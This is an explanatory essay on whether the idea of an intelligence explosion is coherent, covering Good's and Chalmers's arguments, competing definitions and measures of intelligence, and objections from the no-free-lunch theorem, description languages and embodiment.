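# Does the idea of an intelligence explosion make sense? What intelligence is, how it is measured, and what repeated self-improvement could increase

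## The argument for an intelligence explosion and what it would take for it to make sense

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise of machine intelligence to a level far above that of the cleverest person. It would come from a loop in which people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine designs a better one, and so on. The general process, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems that then do the same, is called recursive self-improvement. This process could also be slow or stop after a few rounds, in which case it would not be an explosion. Many writers call an intelligence explosion "the singularity", a term that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced in 1983, though they also use it for looser ideas about technological change.

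The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. The widely quoted version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", an intelligence explosion would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

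The first step of this argument is close to true by definition, because a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual activity also beats them at designing machines. The later steps depend on what the new machines are "better" at. Each has to be better at designing machines for the process to repeat. For the result to be an explosion of intelligence, and not just of skill at machine design, the machines also have to be better at many other things, and the total gain has to be large. Good's definition guarantees none of this for the later machines, and he declined even to guess at the principles on which they would work.

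For decades, people discussed the idea of an intelligence explosion largely outside universities, on internet forums, in popular books and media, and at workshops organised by enthusiasts. The discussion matters more now because AI systems do a growing share of the work of building AI (at Anthropic they write over 80% of the approved code). But people mean quite different things by the term. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, uses it for a speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, uses it for a speed-up in science, technology and intellectual life as a whole. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024),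 argues against the claim that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. AI progress could speed up a great deal without that happening. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. That result is hard to interpret without knowing which of these meanings each expert had in mind.

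### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument so that anyone who rejects it has to say which part is wrong. He distinguishes three levels. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument then runs:

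1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is more cautious than most believers in an explosion would be. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a ban or a simple lack of interest would each be a defeater. Chalmers does not define a defeater as whatever prevents an explosion, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

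He has two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should be able to do it faster. He also mentions machine learning as another possible route, and today's AI systems came from it.

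The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Having babies reliably produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Brain simulation has a similar limit, because past a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. By contrast, people can nearly always improve the programs and learning algorithms they write. Anyone who rejects the premise has to hold that humans happen to be at a peak of possible intelligence, or at a lesser peak with no easy path upward, or that we can create intelligence up to our own level but no further. Chalmers finds none of these very plausible, and they do seem implausible, if only because each makes the human level special for no apparent reason.

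The third premise uses Good's loop. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Suppose that every system in the series can build a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ. Then the *n*th system is at least *n* × δ above AI₀, so a finite number of steps will reach AI++, however far away it is. If AI++ is 100 × δ above AI₀, for example, a hundred steps are enough, so the argument doesn't require infinite intelligence or a loop that runs forever.

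The argument depends on δ staying the same size. If one generation gains 10 points, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, the total never reaches 20. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that shrinking gains approach a limit in this way. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his definitions already exclude shrinking gains. That is correct, but it leaves open whether real systems could keep producing gains of the full size. To argue that they could, he relies on a "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

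How fast intelligence rises matters as much as how high it gets, because a slow rise to the same level would not be an explosion. The economist Robin Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, since human intelligence is rising anyway. Average IQ scores have gone up by about three points per decade (the Flynn effect). Chalmers replied that three centuries of this would add 90 points, which might amount to AI+ but nothing like AI++.

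Chalmers explicitly assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems, including systems as different as a person and a program. Without this, he says, the notions of AI+ and AI++ do not make sense. For simplicity, he supposes a measure that gives every system a value. He also assumes that intelligence is distinct from speed, so a machine that does exactly what it did before, only faster, has not become more intelligent. An intelligence explosion is therefore different from a "speed explosion", in which faster computers design still faster computers, a loop Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Either explosion could in principle happen without the other.

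Chalmers also stipulates that intelligence is measured by behaviour alone. This sets aside the question of whether machines are conscious or "really" understand anything, and it weakens the argument very little, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. The other assumptions are much harder to grant. Chalmers later agreed with the AI researcher Marcus Hutter that gains in speed are not easy to distinguish from gains in intelligence. He suggested separating faster hardware from better algorithms and then stipulating which of them counts as "intelligence". Whether a given run of progress was an *intelligence* explosion would then depend partly on that stipulation.

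### How the claim could fail to make sense

People who find the whole idea confused may have any of four complaints in mind.

There may be no single property that rises. Athletic ability is several things, so there is no good answer to whether a sprinter, a weightlifter or a marathon runner is the most athletic. If intelligence is like that, there may be no most intelligent human, and "more intelligent than the most intelligent human" may not refer to anything. The writer Kevin Kelly, on his website The Technium, concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension. That doesn't follow, because anyone would agree that a person who beat all three athletes at their own events was the better athlete, and Good defined his ultraintelligent machine in just this way, as superior in every intellectual activity. The objection does apply to the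 intermediate steps of the loop, if each machine is better than the last at some things and worse at others.

Intelligence might instead have an order but no amounts. A list of finishing places in a race tells you who beat whom, but without the times you cannot tell whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour. AI+ requires only an order, but AI++ requires more, because "as far above us as we are above a mouse" compares the sizes of two gaps. The same is true of δ, which is also a gap. Chalmers grants that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails, and he asks for a measure that fits our intuitive judgements. We don't know how far those judgements extend to gaps between humans and machines that nobody has met. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, thinks that this problem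 is much less widely recognised than the familiar dispute over what intelligence is. He points out that even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems, it would remain very unclear what numbers to give them.

Superintelligence can also be defined without referring to gaps in intelligence. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology of 2010. A system could pass or fail that standard even if intelligence had no units. But the standard can't be used to tell whether successive steps towards it are growing or shrinking, which was the purpose of δ.

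Intelligence might also come in meaningful amounts but have a low maximum. In noughts and crosses, a player who makes no mistakes cannot lose, and no successor can improve on that. If intelligence in general were like this, with the best humans already near the top, nothing could be far more intelligent than any human. Ord separates limits of intelligence itself from limits set by the available energy, the type of chip, the type of algorithm or the training data. Only a limit of intelligence itself threatens the idea of AI++; the others would stop the process early but leave the idea meaningful. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to come close to an upper bound. That is a fair reply to the claim that the limit is exactly at our level, but a weaker one to the claim that it is moderately higher, which would allow AI+ but not AI++.

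Finally, the thing that grows quickly may not be intelligence. Ord uses the term "labour explosion" for what happens in recent mathematical models where AI systems do research as well as a human does and use computing power more and more efficiently. The amount of work increases, but the workers don't become more intelligent. This could still change the world drastically, and Chalmers allows that a modest gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have at least some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion. But a labour explosion doesn't support the idea of minds as far beyond ours as ours are beyond those of mice.

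### Incoherent or merely improbable

Saying that an intelligence explosion makes no sense is different from saying that it will not happen. An argument like Good's can fail even when every word in it has a clear meaning. At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience pointed out to Chalmers that Good's reasoning might apply equally well to teaching. A superteacher would be a teacher whom we have trained to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is itself a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. This argument is intelligible, because we know roughly what a better teacher is and could test the pupils. Yet hardly anyone expects a teaching explosion, and Chalmers suggests several reasons why it might not happen. We may be unable to train the first superteacher, a teacher who is 10% better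 may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and there is a limit to what human brains can learn.

Much of the criticism of the intelligence explosion is of this sort. Thorstad argues that the hypothesis rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not adequately supported, which presupposes that those assumptions mean something. Chan and colleagues take the prospect very seriously but still list four frictions that could prevent it: new ideas may get harder to find, computing power and data may run short, some research tasks may resist automation, and some processes, such as long training runs, take time no matter who runs them. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation, since humans or machines may choose not to build the next system.

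Evidence can bear on all of these. One can measure how quickly research gets harder, or wait to see whether governments impose a ban. But no experiment can show whether a machine is a hundred times as intelligent as a person if "a hundred times as intelligent" has no meaning. Someone who thinks the idea is incoherent therefore cannot also give it a 5% chance. Anyone who does assign it a probability should be able to say what would count as an intelligence explosion. A measured acceleration of AI research would count under the definition used by Chan and colleagues. It would not be enough under Chalmers's definition, because the acceleration could come from machines that were faster or more numerous but no more intelligent.

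## What "more intelligent" could mean

We need a definition of intelligence to tell whether a machine is more intelligent than its predecessor, and not just faster or running in more copies. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter, quotes nearly twenty definitions from psychologists before proposing its own. This section compares five definitions that people have applied to machines, because an "explosion" would be a different event under each.

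### The general factor in test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explains the pattern. To calculate *g*, a statistician gives many people many tests and finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the difference between people as possible. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this one number typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human scores. IQ tests are meant to estimate *g*.

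The statistic is very well established, but it is much less clear that a single capacity in the brain produces it. Tests might instead correlate because each draws on many small abilities and any two tests share some of them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet compares g with physical fitness. Scores in running, swimming and sit-ups would also correlate, and a statistician could extract a general factor from them, but fitness depends on many interdependent things, such as lung capacity and muscle. If g is like that, a machine can raise its g only by improving the parts.

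Krakauer applied the same method to 19 language models and five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variance. This was partly because later models are better at everything, but the figure was still 77% after he subtracted the trend over time. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found 66% across 591 models. So AI models have, if anything, been more uniformly good or bad across tests than people are. This may not last. On a set of four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 64% with the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But the lower figure comes from only four models and could easily be due to chance.

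An explosion of g is hard to define because a g score only shows where a test-taker stands within a group. Suppose three models score 10, 20 and 30 on every test, and then all of them triple their scores to 30, 60 and 90. Relative to the spread of the group, each is as far from the average as before, so their g scores haven't changed. Comparing every new model with a fixed group of old ones avoids this problem. Krakauer set the weakest model in his sample, Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, at 0 and the strongest, OpenAI's o1-preview from 2024, at 100. But a model with full marks on all five benchmarks would score somewhat above 100, and no later model could score higher.

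### Success in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that owes nothing to human tests. Informally, they take intelligence to be an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it, which they call universal intelligence, is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent: a rule that picks the next action, given everything the agent has observed and done so far.
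- μ is an environment, such as a game of chess. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter only allow environments in which this total never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.
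- Σ means that one adds up the results for every such environment that a computer could simulate.

An agent's universal intelligence is its expected success across all these environments, with the simpler ones counting more. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would get a very low score because it can only play chess, which takes a fairly long program to describe and so counts for little. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would do better, because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

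The extra weight for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights, and sometimes the ranking of agents, also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops a practical substitute.

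Speed has no effect on Υ. In this framework the agent and the environment take turns, with no time limit on the agent's moves, so two machines that always choose the same actions are equally intelligent, even if one takes a second per move and the other a century. Legg and Hutter state explicitly that efficiency is not part of intelligence. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain would not lead us to call it more intelligent than a human.

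An explosion of universal intelligence would be a rapid rise in success across all these environments, towards a maximum set by the definition. The definition gives the simplest environments most of the weight, so a machine that already did well in those could progress from solving school exercises to making major scientific discoveries while its Υ barely increased.

### Efficiency in learning and in acting

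Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by success at tasks. With unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, developers can make a system excel at any task they know about in advance, but that success doesn't show how well it would handle a new one. He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get a similar amount of practice at tasks that nobody knew about in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

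Comparing systems across different tasks also requires knowing how far each task goes beyond the practice for it. Chollet calls this "generalization difficulty" and defines it as a fraction. The denominator is the length of the shortest program that solves the task well enough in new situations. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that could produce this solution from the simplest program that performed perfectly during practice. The fraction is close to 0 if practice was enough and close to 1 if it barely helped.

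The computer scientist Yuri Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, shows that this fraction depends heavily on the choice of programming language. If the two lengths are 1 and 100 bits, the difficulty is 1/100. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, it becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost exactly 1, so the same task goes from nearly the easiest possible to nearly the hardest. Gurevich doesn't think this matters much for Chollet's basic idea, which doesn't need the formula. Chollet says that many definitions of intelligence may be valid and that he only wants a useful one.

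Under Chollet's definition, an intelligence explosion would be a series of machines that each needed much less practice than the last to learn something new. They would not have to know more than their predecessors or be better at any familiar task.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, has proposed a different kind of efficiency, optimisation power divided by resources used. Optimisation power is a system's ability to bring about outcomes that rank high in its own preferences, and it can be measured in bits. If only one in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the one a system achieves, the system has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power. Yudkowsky divides by resources because a program that finds a good bridge design after trying a dozen seems more intelligent than one that tries billions to find an equally good design.

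Under this definition, a thermostat might have a better ratio than a team of engineers, because it reaches its target temperature with almost no energy or computation. Requiring success in many different domains would exclude thermostats, but then one has to decide how much each domain counts. One also has to decide how much each resource counts, since one system may use less energy and another less time. The ratio could also explode without any machine doing anything new, if machines did the same work with ever fewer resources. This could still matter a great deal, because the resources saved would allow more machines to run, but it would be a labour explosion in Ord's sense.

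### A profile of separate abilities

The fifth option is to give up on a single quantity and list abilities one by one. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human cognition and gave each a maximum of 10 percentage points. Their results for two OpenAI models, both now well behind the best, were:

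| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total depends on which abilities are included and how their scores are combined. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises a version of the theory with sixteen broad abilities, including smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out physical abilities, and they say that other weights would also be reasonable. They warn that a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired because it cannot store any new memories. They also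 compare a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest parts. If that were taken literally and the weakest ability set the score, both models would get zero, and the measure would show no progress between 2023 and 2025.

But no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 does better on seven of the ten abilities and equally well on the other three.

This scale could not show an intelligence explosion, because it stops at 100%, the level of a highly proficient adult. Measuring one would require harder tests for each ability, and some abilities can't improve much beyond the human level. For example, once a machine transcribes every spoken word correctly, its speech recognition can't get much better.

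### One system, five verdicts

Suppose that a language model answers 20% of the questions correctly on each of several benchmarks. Its developers then let it use a hundred times as much computation per question, so that it can try many approaches and check its work, and it gets 60%. They have not retrained it or given it any new information. Whether it has become more intelligent depends on the definition:

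| Definition | More intelligent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General factor (g) | Yes, compared with a fixed group of models | It has moved up within the group. If every model tripled its scores, none would move. |
| Universal intelligence | Yes, but perhaps only slightly | Computation costs nothing, but benchmark questions are complex and so have tiny weights. |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Yes, if the questions were unlike its training | It has got more skill out of the same knowledge and practice. |
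| Optimisation power divided by resources | No, much less intelligent | If scores stand in for optimisation power, 20 points per unit of computation have become 0.6. |
| Profile of abilities | No overall answer without weights | It is better at reasoning and mathematics, slower, and no better at storing memories. |

Everyone in this example agrees about what happened, so further tests of the model wouldn't settle the matter. Some details would change a verdict, though. If the developers had used the extra computation to train the model on far more examples, Chollet could say that the higher scores came from those examples and didn't show greater intelligence.

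Now suppose that a year later the developers get the same answers with a hundredth of the computation. The model still scores 60%, but now uses only the original amount of computation. Its universal intelligence hasn't changed this year, because its answers are the same. Measured by optimisation power per unit of resources, it is a hundred times as intelligent as it was last year and three times as intelligent as it was at the start. Intelligence rose over the whole period under both definitions, but in different years, so one person could report an intelligence explosion in a year when another saw no change.

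### Whether there is one thing to increase

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) conclude that we should stop trying to rank minds on a single scale. They think of intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition. But they argue that any way of weighing all the possible goals and environments against each other is arbitrary. They say someone could build a "Model X" that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there would always be an equally plausible "Model Y" that gives a very different result.

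They call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to be "strange intelligence". A strange intelligence is far better than people at some things and worse at others, and even within one field it may combine brilliant insights with errors that hardly any human would make. In one of their examples, an image-recognition program that is normally very accurate mislabels a photograph after someone alters it too slightly for people to notice. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) showed experimentally that such programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, although critics had taken the errors as proof that the programs don't understand anything. So one absurd mistake doesn't prove that a system is unintelligent, just as optical illusions don't prove that people are. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't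 prove that a machine is good at anything else.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply this to the intelligence explosion. A graph of exponential growth in intelligence has time on one axis and intelligence on the other. They write that without a linear ordering of intelligence, "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially".

They are right that no set of weights is uniquely correct, so any precise figure for a machine's intelligence is arbitrary. Some comparisons are still possible, such as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They also say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that different abilities are only weakly correlated. The evidence is partly against them on this point, because the correlations were strong in the benchmark results that Krakauer studied, and one number captured most of the differences between models. But those models came from companies that were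 trying to improve everything at once. If machines selected their successors for skill at AI research alone, the other abilities might not keep up.

A related charge is that the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that did most to make the intelligence explosion widely known, only seems to work because the meaning of "intelligence" changes partway through. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", which makes intelligence a bundle of skills. But when he discusses how fast it could grow, he treats it as a single quantity, whose rate of growth equals the design effort that goes into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. A machine that surpasses us in every skill would obviously surpass us at building AI, but a bundle of skills provides no single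 number to put into the equation. The equation makes sense if intelligence is a single quantity, but then a machine could have a lot of it and still be poor at designing chips or running experiments.

The charge shows that Bostrom's argument is missing a premise, but not that the idea is incoherent. Like Good's, the argument needs machines to get better at nearly everything else as they get better at building AI. If they do, one can speak loosely of intelligence as a single quantity; otherwise one has to follow each skill separately. A loop of self-improvement doesn't strictly need a single quantity, since several skills can feed into one another. But whether the skills rise together is an empirical question that can't be settled by the definition of superintelligence.

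Scott Alexander's blog post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) argues that an intelligence explosion doesn't require intelligence to be any less fuzzy than other ordinary concepts, such as strength. When we say that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, we mean that Tyson would beat her at boxing, wrestling, lifting weights and so on. We use one word because these abilities usually go together, even though nobody can say whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger. Alexander thinks the same is true of intelligence. Verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, have a correlation of 0.72, which is close to the 0.76 correlation between the strength of a person's left-hand and right-hand grip.

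He then imagines a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become even stronger. This is a kind of "strength explosion", and people can understand it without an exact theory of strength. In the same way, machines that are good enough at designing chips could make bigger and better machines. Alexander claims only that this is coherent, not that it will happen.

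The claim that "more intelligent" is meaningless seems wrong, because Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler whatever weights one gives to different mental abilities.

It helps less with the single steps of Chalmers's loop, because a machine and its immediate successor may be more like Tyson and Schwarzenegger. One can instead compare machines many generations apart, since the later one may well be better at almost everything, but this comparison would not show whether the steps were growing or shrinking.

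The steroid box has the same limitation, because someone who has emptied it gets no stronger by opening it again. Alexander even counts the invention of writing as a past intelligence explosion, along with iodine supplements, which raised the average IQ of whole populations by a few points. If a few IQ points are enough, intelligence explosions are certainly possible, but they are nothing like what Good had in mind. Alexander also expects machines so far ahead of us that it will feel appropriate to compare the gap to the one between humans and chimpanzees. Because that claim is about the size of a gap, it needs more than his rough concept of intelligence.

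## Whether intelligence is relative to tasks, surroundings and tools

Critics of the intelligence explosion often call intelligence "relative". They may mean that it depends on the task, on the language used to describe the tasks, on a body and a culture, or on the choice of rivals. For example, Einstein was better than a toddler at any mental task that people would think of testing, but he would not have discovered relativity if he had grown up alone in a forest. In a universe without regularities, his theories would have been no better than the toddler's guesses. Each of the critics' claims is true to some extent, so the question is how much of the argument for an explosion it affects.

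### Relative to the task

The mathematical version of the objection uses the "no free lunch" theorem. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) considered methods that look for the best of a finite number of options by checking them one at a time. They proved that any two such methods do equally well on average over all possible problems, if one counts only how many different options each checks. For example, a method that always moves towards better options does no better on average than one that always moves towards worse ones.

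A small example shows how this works. Four boxes stand in a row, two of them contain a prize, and Anna and Ben each want to find one prize. Anna opens the boxes from left to right. Ben starts with box 2 and then tries boxes 3, 1 and 4. There are six ways to place the prizes, and the table gives the number of boxes that each of them has to open:

| Boxes with prizes | Anna (1, 2, 3, 4) | Ben (2, 3, 1, 4) |
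|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1⅔** | **1⅔** |

When the prizes are in neighbouring boxes (the top three rows), Ben needs 1⅓ tries on average and Anna needs 2. When they are not, these averages are swapped. Across all the rows, Ben and Anna both average 1⅔ tries, as does every other order of opening the boxes. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) gives the general formula that if *n* out of *X* options are good, every method needs (*X* + 1)/(*n* + 1) tries on average, which is 1⅔ here.

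François Chollet, who defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, used the theorem in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He wrote that it proves there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that we can only understand intelligence with respect to a specific problem. If so, a machine that is better than its predecessor at some problems must be worse at others, and a long series of such machines would make no progress overall.

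This argument proves too much, because by the same reasoning humans are no more intelligent than mice. In its basic form, the theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, and the vast majority of possible problems have no pattern. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) uses the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years, which under this assumption is just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem a trivial statement about random problems and thought that citing it to show the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

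Igel and Toussaint showed that the theorem applies exactly when every way of shuffling the same good and bad results among the options is equally likely. The problems don't all need equal weight. Very simple regularities can break this condition. For example, it fails for any set of problems in which the best option is never right next to the worst, because some shuffles would put them side by side.

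Wolpert and Macready accept that no one faces a completely patternless set of problems in practice, but they warn that a pattern helps only a method that suits it. If the prizes are always in neighbouring boxes, Ben's method is better than Anna's, but knowing only that some pattern exists would give no reason to prefer his. So a machine needs assumptions that fit our world. Finding them seems possible, since *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the learning problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it.

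These assumptions can also be quite broad. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky compares several ways of predicting a series of coin tosses. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and bad for most others. A rule by the mathematician Laplace learns from experience. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). It gets close to the right figure for the 73% coin after a couple of hundred tosses, and it works just as well for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. But if the results keep repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule only learns that the chance of heads is about a third, while a person soon notices the pattern and predicts every toss. The person is more general than Laplace's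 rule, which is more general than the fixed 73%. Being more general doesn't help with a fair coin, but it makes the predictions only slightly worse.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make a more practical form of the objection in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that a system with limited energy will do better if it concentrates on a few tasks, and that a system which spread its energy over infinitely many tasks would have none left for any of them. That is a good reason not to expect a machine that excels at everything computable, but Good's ultraintelligent machine only has to excel at the intellectual activities of humans, which are many but finite. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore rules out an intelligence explosion only in a world without patterns that machines can learn, where nobody could be intelligent.

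### Relative to the description language

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence avoids the no-free-lunch problem by giving more weight to environments with short descriptions, but the length of a description depends on the programming language used. Choosing a language means choosing a "reference machine", the idealised computer that runs the programs.

For many purposes the choice of description language hardly matters. If a 1,000-bit program can translate one language into another, no description gets more than 1,000 bits longer in translation. Someone who uses the descriptions only to predict a sequence will make a limited number of extra mistakes after switching languages. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that there is no such guarantee for agents that also act.

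Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to have the highest possible universal intelligence, though no real computer could run it. Suppose the language used to describe possible worlds gives by far the shortest description to a world with a trap. Everything goes on normally while the agent does nothing, but if it ever does anything else, it gets no reward for the rest of time. With this language, AIXI will do nothing unless it expects almost no reward from doing nothing. It can't discover that the trap doesn't exist, because a world with the trap looks identical to one without it until the agent sets it off. They proved that one can build a trap like this around any behaviour a computer program could produce.

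The choice of language also affects the intelligence scores. One choice puts AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and another puts the score of an agent that always does nothing arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

One could rule out such a perverse language by requiring one that is easy to translate into some standard language, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard. That choice matters more here than it does for length. People had to agree on the length of a metre, but this doesn't make length subjective. Switching from metres to feet never changes which of two people is taller, whereas switching reference machines can change which of two agents is more intelligent.

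GPT-5 was at least as good as GPT-4 at all ten abilities, so we could compare them without choosing weights. We can't do that here, because Leike and Hutter also proved that, over all computable environments, no agent is ever at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere. There is always some strange environment where the agent we would call stupid does better. To say that one agent is better overall, we have to leave some environments out or give them little weight.

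In practice, people care about the environments they live in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that agents with built-in knowledge of the Earth can do better than AIXI in these environments, and that nobody would want to ride in a car that AIXI was driving.

So the claim that machines' universal intelligence will explode has no definite meaning until someone specifies the reference machine, and for some reference machines it would be uninteresting even if true. But this problem is specific to one measure. It doesn't affect an explosion defined by tasks such as proving theorems or designing chips, because whether a chip works doesn't depend on the programming language used to describe it.

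### Relative to body, surroundings and culture

Most of Chollet's essay is about real minds and doesn't depend on the theorem. He thinks intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. An octopus's brain is specialised for an octopus's life, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. Children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, never acquire language or other human behaviour. He concludes that improving the brain alone can't make a mind arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up only the conveyor belt doesn't increase a factory's output.

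Yudkowsky replies that a mind certainly needs some experience of its surroundings, but that this doesn't tell us how much. People learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which their ancestors never had to do, and he expects that they could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console. If an AI needed three days to learn to use an octopus's body, that would hardly matter. On children who grow up in the wild, he argues that nearly all children in the past grew up among other people, so natural selection didn't favour brains that could develop without them, but this doesn't rule out engineers building a machine that could.

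His main example is the board game Go. Human players built up their knowledge of it over many generations, and no one could become a master starting from nothing. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, started with only the rules and, by playing against itself, became far better than any human within three days.

This shows that a machine can sometimes do without human culture. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because the rules are fully known and a computer can play as many practice games against itself as it needs. A machine can't find out how a new drug affects people this way. AI research is somewhere in between, since the experiments run on computers but many are slow and expensive.

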